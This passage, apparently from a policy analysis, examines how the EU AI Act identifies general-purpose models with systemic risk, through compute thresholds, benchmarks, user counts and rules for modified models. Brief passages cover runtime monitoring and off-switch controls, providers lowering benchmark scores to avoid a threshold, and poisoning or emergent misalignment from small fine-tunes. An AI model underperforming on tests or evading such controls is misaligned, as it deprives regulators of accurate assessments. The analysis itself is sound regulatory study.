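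Post-training causes a similar problem more quickly. Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements made after pre-training had the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was about 14%. They would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count because it uses so little, developers repeat it often, and the established scaling laws describe only pre-training.

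Recital 111 counts fine-tuning compute toward the total, but this makes little practical difference. If a developer pre-trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1% for fine-tuning, the official total rises to 4.04 × 10^24. If the fine-tuning works as well as a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs as though the total were 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. The total doesn't reflect that gain, whether or not it includes fine-tuning compute.

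Erben and colleagues describe a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68%, and the fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Small models trained this way seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones, so size still seems to matter. But a developer can improve one chosen skill with little extra compute, and a single skill may be enough to make a model dangerous.

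Reinforcement learning has increased the compute used in post-training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training. Adding that to the estimate for V3 gives about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold. Erben and colleagues would excuse providers from detailed accounting if the post-training share were below 20%, which puts R1 right at their limit. They admit that a year earlier they would probably not have expected post-training to use so much compute.

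As that share grows, total compute may again become a better guide to ability, but only if it includes the attempts the model learns from. The short formula above can miss most of them. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, which seems right because the searches produced the program's training material.

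Compute is harder to count sensibly for distillation, in which a smaller or cheaper model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a strong model that uses 400 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens of training text. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A student model with 30 billion parameters then trains on ten trillion tokens, including that trillion, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the threshold, even if training the strong model took 10^26.

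Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher model understates the compute behind the student. But counting all of it would also be misleading, since a small student may learn only a little from a very large teacher, and a thousand students could learn from the same one. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to calculate how much of the teacher's compute each student has effectively received.

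Developers can also choose their methods with the line in mind, and any fixed definition of compute gives them some reason to do so.

### Computation after release

Under Recital 111, only compute used before deployment counts, but a model can become more capable afterwards if it uses more compute for each task, known as inference compute. It may write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that growth in inference compute could stop regulation based on training-compute thresholds from working.

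He cites research in which ten times more inference compute often improved results about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. From this he derives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That is four tenfold increases, so the exponent rises by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, from 24 to 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

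Ord cautions that many methods reach a plateau beyond which extra computation does not help, and that the benefit is greatest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But developers have been raising the plateau. OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

Cost also limits the danger, because the user has to pay for the extra computation on every task. That would keep most people from running a small model this way all the time, but it offers less protection against a well-funded group with one important task, which is the case Ord expects to arise first.

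Ord based part of his argument on reports that pre-training beyond the scale of GPT-4 had stopped bringing large gains, but developers kept increasing training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4. Ord also considers a future in which developers mainly use inference inside the training process, for example to write better training data. Since Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation, much of that compute would count towards the threshold.

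Adding inference compute to the legal total would not work well. Ord points out that the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, whereas inference compute depends on how someone uses a model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. He suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

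*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, the United States' Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice for frontier AI, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. The comparison is less broad than it sounds, because the American order is no longer in force and the British code is not law. It is also slightly unfair to the AI Act, which requires the provider of a model above its training-compute threshold to report serious incidents that happen after release. But no amount of inference compute can trigger the presumption in Article 51(2).

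Ansari then lists twenty ways to monitor or control models while they run:

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Examples | Technology already in commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what a model does | 6 | Counting the tokens in each request; tracing requests to an account | 4 |
| Verifying the records | 7 | Signed logs of an agent's tool use; mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer | 4 |
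| Limiting what a model does | 7 | Output filters; limits on the number of requests; permissions for agents; an off-switch | 7 |

For fifteen of the twenty, a major provider already uses the underlying technology, but a billing record or an off-switch built for business reasons may not satisfy a regulator. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second assessor checked seven and agreed on five.

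These tools could still help with Ord's example. A provider that charges by the token already knows which accounts use unusually large amounts of computation, so a law could require it to examine those accounts more closely. Most of them would presumably belong to researchers and programmers, and checking their activity would intrude on their privacy. The approach would also fail for an open-weight model running on someone's own computers, where no provider sees the requests.

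### A first filter

In 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published one of the best-known critiques of compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the thresholds are shortsighted because they ignore improvements at inference and assume a stable relationship between compute and capability. More compute does not always mean more risk, and a threshold that seems sensible today may soon be obsolete.

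Heim and Koessler agree that she identifies real problems, but think she misjudges what the thresholds are for. They see compute as a first filter for choosing which models the regulator should look at. Evaluations and risk assessments then help determine what the developer must do about those models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork. If the law also imposes precautions at that stage, Heim and Koessler want it to allow any that prove unnecessary to be removed.

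The AI Act mostly follows this pattern, since the measures a provider takes against systemic risk depend partly on its evaluations. But the provider must protect the model against theft and attack once it is classified as having systemic risk, so the threshold does more than select models for examination.

The filter argument responds well to the complaint that compute is too crude to determine safety measures. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, but it first has to learn that the model is dangerous, and only providers of models above the threshold have to notify it. Algorithmic progress, distillation and inference compute all make it more likely that the threshold will miss a dangerous model.

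The compute threshold also misses specialised models. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. A model that designs proteins could pose a serious risk with a small fraction of that training compute. Lowering the threshold would not necessarily bring such a model into the chapter, because it may not be general-purpose. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with part of this problem.

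### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's public list has 33 models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. It could not confidently rule out that another 22 models also reach that level. The list counts each large training run once and leaves out later fine-tuned versions. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

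Many of these estimates are uncertain because developers often do not publish the figures. When they don't, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It checked this method on models whose compute is known. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly putting the model above the 10^25 threshold. Providers know their own totals, so this is mainly a problem for outsiders who want to know whether a provider should have notified the Commission.

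*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The count was 33 in mid-2025, so it would have to grow by about 58% a year to reach 165. Epoch AI's list can't be used to check the forecast, because it ends only a few months after the forecast was published.

Kumar and Manning expect 45 to 148 models to exceed a threshold of 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 at the start of 2027 and over 200 at the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give roughly 110 to 120 at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts imply that a regulator who wants to examine only a few dozen models will have to keep raising the threshold.

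Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and both of the listed models from the French company Mistral would fall below the new threshold.

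Whether that is an improvement depends on what the threshold is meant to track. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold that tracks the most advanced models has to rise. But a model that can help with a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach that level with less compute.

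Erben and colleagues recognise this conflict. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so could bring in many old models, and would leave models that reach dangerous capabilities with less compute to other rules. They add that society may adapt, for example by using newer models to find and repair the software flaws that older ones could exploit. This is a sensible way to use a small regulator's time, but it makes those other rules much more important. With a threshold of 10^26, the distilled student in the example above would be at less than 3% of the limit.

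Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, so each change needs a decision.

The Commission has been slow to decide whether to change the threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on a possible update (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary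 legislation*). But by April 2026 it had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Ansari's comparison of September 2026 still gives 10^25 as the threshold in force, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

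## Could capability tests or user counts replace the compute threshold?

Capability tests measure something closer to what the AI Act regulates than compute does, but none is yet reliable enough to replace the threshold. User counts are easier to collect, but they indicate a different and mostly milder kind of risk.

Training compute is only a stand-in for the Act's real criterion, which is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(1)(a), the evidence should come from "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but the Act does not name a specific test.

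### Designation below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those set out in Article 51(1)(a). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

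Formally, the duty to notify the Commission depends on high-impact capabilities, so a provider whose model falls below the compute threshold may have to notify too. Without an official test for those capabilities, however, the provider can hardly know whether the duty applies, because compute is the only clear signal in practice.

Annex XIII contains the criteria that the Commission must take into account. RTR's *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, sets them out:

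- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
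- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not rank these criteria, and it sets only one numerical threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Each business counts once, whatever its size, so a company whose app serves ten million consumers adds only one to the total, although those consumers may count under the last criterion. The presumption covers only reach, so the Commission must still decide whether the model belongs in the upper level.

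This flexibility would let the European Commission designate a fairly small model that works unusually well as an agent. The Commission explains in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But it does not appear to have designated any model by decision by early December 2026, so there is no precedent for how it would weigh strong test results against modest size.

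The Joint Research Centre's collection of six outside studies is the most direct official attempt to give such decisions a technical basis. The European Commission (2025) announced it in October 2025. The study by Erben and colleagues covers compute thresholds, and the other five cover modified models, generality, capability, safety benchmarks and reach.

### Measuring generality

A model must be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk under the Act. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) draw on psychologists' theories of human intelligence to measure generality. They select four of fourteen abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

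Annotated Demand Levels is a proposed alternative to the usual method of averaging a model's accuracy across benchmarks, which can mislead because 40% on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 70% on an easy one. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, and the current set has more than 16,000 rated questions. Testers then run the model they want to classify on these questions. Its score for an ability is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. At each level, the testers leave out questions that demand a higher level of another ability, so that a model does not seem bad at arithmetic because it misunderstood a difficult text.

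Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly at reasoning level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its reasoning score is 4. If its other three scores are 4.5, 4 and 3, its average is about 3.9. A rule that requires an average of 4 would exclude this model, but a rule that requires three of the four scores to reach 4 would include it.

Such choices strongly affect which real models count as general-purpose. With a required average of 4.0, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 qualifies with a score of 4.13, but Llama 3.1 405B does not, with 3.73. Llama would fall entirely outside the model chapter, although its training compute is nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI's GPT-4o also fails, with 3.90, yet the study's text cites it as a model that a threshold of 4.0 correctly includes. All three are well above Recital 98's rough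 yardstick of a billion parameters.

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, and a lower one would include Llama and GPT-4o again. To make the levels meaningful, they suggest tying them to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 can solve a task at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Testers would need about 100,000 volunteers to expect a single correct answer at level 5, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions or recruit experts. A threshold of 4.0 would also be strange on this scale, because the Act requires a model to perform tasks "competently", which hardly means succeeding at tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do.

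### Combining benchmarks into one score

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest testing directly whether a model is among the most advanced. They run the model on several benchmarks and combine the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across models. This works well if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, because a single number then preserves most of the information in the scores.

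Here is an invented example with three models:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Standardised scores | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 50% | −1, −1, 0 | −1.26 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0, 0, −1 | −0.46 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 60% | 1, 1, 1 | 1.72 |

The method first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The averages are 60, 50 and 50, and the standard deviations are 20, 30 and 10. The method then chooses the weights that spread the models' combined scores as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. The weights are 0.63 for knowledge, 0.63 for mathematics and 0.46 for programming. Programming gets less weight because its scores are less correlated with the other two.

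The combined score preserves 79% of the variation in the table. Most of the variation it loses is A's advantage over B in programming. If a regulator used B as the borderline model, the stricter duties would not apply to A, even if programming was the ability that mattered.

In their trial, Hobbhahn and colleagues used 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component captured 69% of the variation. Its weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. A model's combined score is the weighted sum of its four results, each between 0 and 1, minus 5.25.

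The paper uses GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as an illustrative threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is above it at 1.83, and Llama 3.1 405B is below it at 0.52. The compute threshold puts Llama above and DeepSeek-V3 below. DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on all four benchmarks, so the capability test is more convincing in this case.

The same trial shows that a capability test can badly underrate a model. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was broken and present the table only as a proof of concept. But a regulator who relied on that score would have exempted a strong model from the stricter duties.

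Leaving out any one benchmark changed the ranking little. That is reassuring about the method in general, but less so for models close to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and less than two percentage points more on GPQA-diamond would have lifted it above GPT-4o. A provider in that position has a reason to make its model score slightly lower. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would hurt the provider's reputation, and that the regulator could rerun the tests and use its own result if that was higher. Reputation is a weak deterrent, because the provider could advertise better results from a different set-up. Rerunning the tests is a stronger safeguard, but it requires a regulator with enough skill and access to get the best results from the model.

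A combined score from capability tests, like compute, measures general ability and can miss one dangerous skill. Capability tests could correct the compute threshold after training, but they could not give the same early warning.

### Saturated tests and a moving frontier

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get almost everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues define this as the three most capable models scoring within one percentage point of the highest possible score. They thought HumanEval might have reached that point by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro was close. If some of the official answers are wrong, the best models may never score above 95%, for example. The regulator would then have to treat a score below 100% as the highest possible.

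Saturation is a legal problem because the Act's definition depends on whether one model matches another. Suppose the best model gets 99% on a saturated benchmark and an older one gets 98%. By score, the older model nearly matches the most advanced one, even if it fails at much harder tasks that the new model can do. Standardising the scores does not help, because 97, 98 and 99 become −1, 0 and 1, just as 40, 60 and 80 do for knowledge in the invented table. A regulator can avoid exaggerating such small differences by keeping weaker models in the table, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, but the best models will then bunch together at the top.

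They would replace saturated benchmarks and update the thresholds every six months. This is sensible given how fast models improve, but a model could change class just because the regulator had changed the benchmarks or thresholds. Burden and colleagues' method handles this better, since testers can add harder questions without changing the scale.

Even with a perfect capability test, a model could lose its systemic-risk classification without changing, because the definition depends on how it compares with the most advanced models. Suppose the best model scores 100 on an ideal scale and the European Commission sets the threshold at 90, so a model that scores 92 counts as having systemic risk. A year later the best model scores 150, the Commission raises the threshold to 135, and the model that scored 92 falls below it with the same abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect this to happen,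 and it fits the Commission's description of systemic risk as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or others with equivalent impact.

Like a rising compute threshold, this makes little sense for an ability that remains dangerous after better models appear. It also means the upper level may not grow even if all models become more dangerous together.

The comparison is also partly circular. Hobbhahn and colleagues place the threshold between the weakest model in the most advanced group and the strongest model outside it, so someone must first decide which models belong in the group. Martino Lena (*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026) argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions.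 She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help a regulator see whether two providers' scores are comparable, but someone would still have to decide how close a model must come to the best one to count as a match.

### Adding safety benchmarks

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a second trigger alongside general capability, based on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or behaves harmfully. The capability trigger would miss a mid-sized model that does poorly on general benchmarks but readily and competently helps with cyberattacks. A good cybersecurity benchmark could catch it.

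To limit the cost, Vanschoren divides testing into two tiers. Every model first takes inexpensive capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed the capability threshold, or that their providers intend for high-risk fields such as medicine, then take detailed safety tests. Other models are generally exempt from the detailed tests unless the quick tests raise a warning. The mid-sized model would therefore normally finish testing after the first tier, before anyone had checked whether it helps with cyberattacks. Adding a short test for each major risk to the first tier would fix this, at some extra cost.

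The benchmarks are also immature, as Vanschoren acknowledges. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many available evaluations test only very specific behaviours or use unreliable questions written by models. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. His main example for loss of control is the "time horizon" of the research group METR, which measures the length of task an agent can complete with 50% reliability. This is a useful measure of capability, but it does not show whether the agent would resist control.

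He also doesn't settle whether failing the safety tests would be enough to put a model in the upper level. On AILuminate, a benchmark that covers twelve hazards, many models fail more than 10% of the time. If failure alone were enough, the upper level might include many models with modest capabilities that are bad at refusing harmful requests. If the model also had to be highly capable, the second trigger would add little. Article 3(65) is also a legal obstacle because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A trigger based only on harmful behaviour would probably require an amendment or a generous reading of "equivalent impact".

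Safety scores also depend heavily on post-training, which users of an open-weight model may be able to undo. A regulator would therefore need to test what such a model can do without its safeguards.

### Counting users

Recital 111 supports a trigger based on reach, since it lists a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The definition in Article 3(65) is narrower, and a recital cannot override an article. The Commission can take reach into account under Annex XIII, but a court might overturn a designation based on reach alone.

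In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Companies that offer the model would report how many people sent it more than a set number of requests in a given month. The regulator would add up these counts for each model.

Suppose three million people access a model through its developer's chatbot, and 5,000 customers use the same model through a programming interface. One of those customers runs an app with two million users. The developer alone would count 3,005,000 users, but if the app's owner also reports, the total rises to 5,005,000. Some people will use both the chatbot and the app and be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

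A more serious limitation is that the number of users can differ greatly from the number of people affected. When a recruiter ranks forty applicants with a chatbot, only the recruiter counts as a user. Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because almost every internet user would otherwise count towards every major model. That is a good practical reason, but the exclusion leaves out many of the people whom AI decisions can harm most. Röttger and colleagues also exclude people who run an open-weight model privately.

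The risks Röttger and colleagues have in mind come mainly from bias. A widely used model whose answers always oppose some policy, or whose stories repeat a stereotype, may gradually influence public opinion even if each conversation has a tiny effect. The model does not have to be especially capable. They think such risks are almost certainly materialising already, but are less severe than the dangers of frontier capabilities, because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

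A user count would be a poor replacement for the compute threshold. It would miss a dangerous new model with few users, and it would apply duties such as protecting the weights against theft to a popular model whose main fault is political bias. The Digital Services Act seems better suited to many of the risks of widely used models, but it covers online services, so it would not add up a model's users across thousands of separate apps.

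Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might become relevant at millions of users, but concede that nobody has the data to set the figure. They would collect reports for several months before setting it. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

### A protein model outside the chapter

ESM3, a family of models from EvolutionaryScale, is a hard case for all these triggers. It works with protein data and does not take or produce human language. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that EvolutionaryScale should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, but that the rules do not appear to require this. Their assessment of the danger is qualitative, and researchers disagree about how much such models add to that danger.

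Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to have "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act does not settle whether many tasks within one science are enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because even its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 weighs against including it, since the recital's examples are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

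Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, ESM3 does not count as one. The indicative test in paragraph 17 requires more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The guidelines focus on language because it is used to communicate, store knowledge and reason (paragraph 19). They also exclude models trained specifically for chess, weather or physical systems.

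Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 model used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the amount in the guidelines. That figure probably belongs to the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters. For the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The small model, which anyone can download, would then also fall below the compute threshold. The argument about language still holds for the large one.

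Because ESM3 fails this first test, the Commission never reaches the question of systemic risk. Yet Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, and Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. Qureshi and colleagues see this as a gap between the Act and the guidelines. The conflict is real but slightly weaker than it looks, because the annex would easily apply to a general language model that also processes biological sequences.

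None of the proposed triggers would reliably cover the protein model ESM3. It could not answer the text questions used for the generality score, the combined benchmark score or most safety benchmarks, and a specialised research tool is unlikely to have millions of users. The best way to cover it is probably the fourth criterion in Annex XIII, which refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output. This criterion would let the Commission compare ESM3 with other protein models instead of with chatbots.

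Before the Commission could designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), it would have to accept that the model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues want it to read the definition in Article 3(63) broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. This would be quick, since the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. But EvolutionaryScale could argue in court that a model confined to proteins is the opposite of general-purpose, and a very broad reading might also cover harmless scientific models.

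They also discuss using other laws, such as export controls or the proposed EU Biotech Act, and amending Article 51 so that the Commission could also designate models that are not general-purpose. The amendment would take longer, but it would fix the actual fault, which is that the Act's rules on systemic risk can apply only to broadly useful models.

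## Who is responsible when a model is modified or its weights are published?

Compute thresholds and capability tests classify a model at one moment, but its developer and users keep changing it. The European Commission interprets the AI Act as keeping the original provider responsible for the model through almost all of these changes. Another company becomes a provider only if it retrains the model on a scale that few can afford. This spares many small firms from duties they could not meet, but it works badly for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one may be able to weaken its safeguards cheaply, and the original provider cannot see or reverse the change.

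### What can change after release

Product law assumes that customers use the same thing that the manufacturer tested. That is roughly true of a lift, but a product built on a language model can behave differently from one week to the next, for several reasons:

| Change | What happens | Does it alter the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A company puts standing instructions before each user's text | No |
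| Retrieval | Software finds relevant documents and adds them to the request | No |
| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further on new examples | Yes, either all of them or a small added set |
| Quantisation | Someone stores the weights with less numerical precision | Yes |
| Merging | Someone combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them | Yes |
| Distillation | A second model learns from the first one's outputs | No, but the second model has weights of its own |
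| Provider update | The developer trains the model further, or changes its prompts or filters | Often |

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) draws the same line between model and system. When a chatbot remembers its user's preferences, for instance, usually only the model's input has changed. The distinction affects which of the Act's two tracks applies, but it is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Quantisation alters the weights but mostly makes a model cheaper to run and somewhat less capable, while retrieval can connect an unaltered model to a hospital's patient records.

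### Changes to a high-risk product

For high-risk systems, the Act uses the concept of a "substantial modification", which comes from older product law. Before sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the high-risk rules. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment, and whoever made the change becomes its provider.

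Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this rule to a retailer that buys a CV screener for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

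It is harder to settle the more ordinary case in which the vendor replaces the screener's language model with a newer version and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. According to Schnurr, the answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes broadly. But Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A vendor can therefore hardly certify the result of an update beforehand, though it can promise to test each new model before installing it.

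A change to one product can also affect another. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital system calculates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to set its alarms after surgery. If the first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, the second system may sound its alarms at the wrong times, although nobody has changed it. This can happen without either system undergoing a substantial modification.

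Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a large one. His paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. The check would add work for such companies, but without it a vendor could gradually replace most of a product and never need a new assessment.

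### The one-third rule

None of this transfers easily to a general-purpose model, which has no intended purpose and has never had a conformity assessment. Recital 97 mentions that people may fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another company's model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

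Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the line is at

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

A law firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of contracts uses about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula, 6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^8. The threshold is some 50,000 times higher, so the firm would need about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach it.

Developers' own fine-tuning also tends to fall well below the threshold. Heim and Koessler wrote that it typically uses about 1% of pre-training compute, which here would be 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3% of the threshold. Even the extensive reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 added only about a quarter to V3's compute. If another company had done that work, it would have produced a model much better at reasoning without becoming a provider under this test.

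The European Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a single absolute figure would treat people who modify large models more harshly. It also expects a modification above the threshold to involve enough new data to justify the duties on copyright and summarising training content.

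If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed figure applies:

| Original model | Line if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | A third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk | A third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

For a model the size of Llama, the fixed figure is only about a quarter of the calculated one. Modifiers therefore gain nothing by not knowing how much compute the developer used, and developers who keep this secret put their customers at a disadvantage.

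A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for the modified model.

The Act presumes that a model trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. But a company that uses the same amount of compute to improve Llama stays just below the one-third threshold, so it does not count as a provider, even though the resulting model would probably be more capable.

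Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a second test from the Commission's consultation, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if its work first pushed the combined compute above 10^25 FLOP. They supported the test because without it, several companies could split the training and avoid the duties. The final guidelines omit it. For a single modification, the omission matters only if the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, since a smaller model would need more than a third extra compute to reach the threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is in that range. Another company could add 28% and bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

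### Cheap changes with large effects

A modification that uses a third of the original compute probably changes a model significantly, but one that uses very little compute can too. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which minimal fine-tuning caused "emergent misalignment", a significant and unexpected change in a model's behaviour. An attacker can also do a lot of damage by slipping a few malicious examples into the training data.

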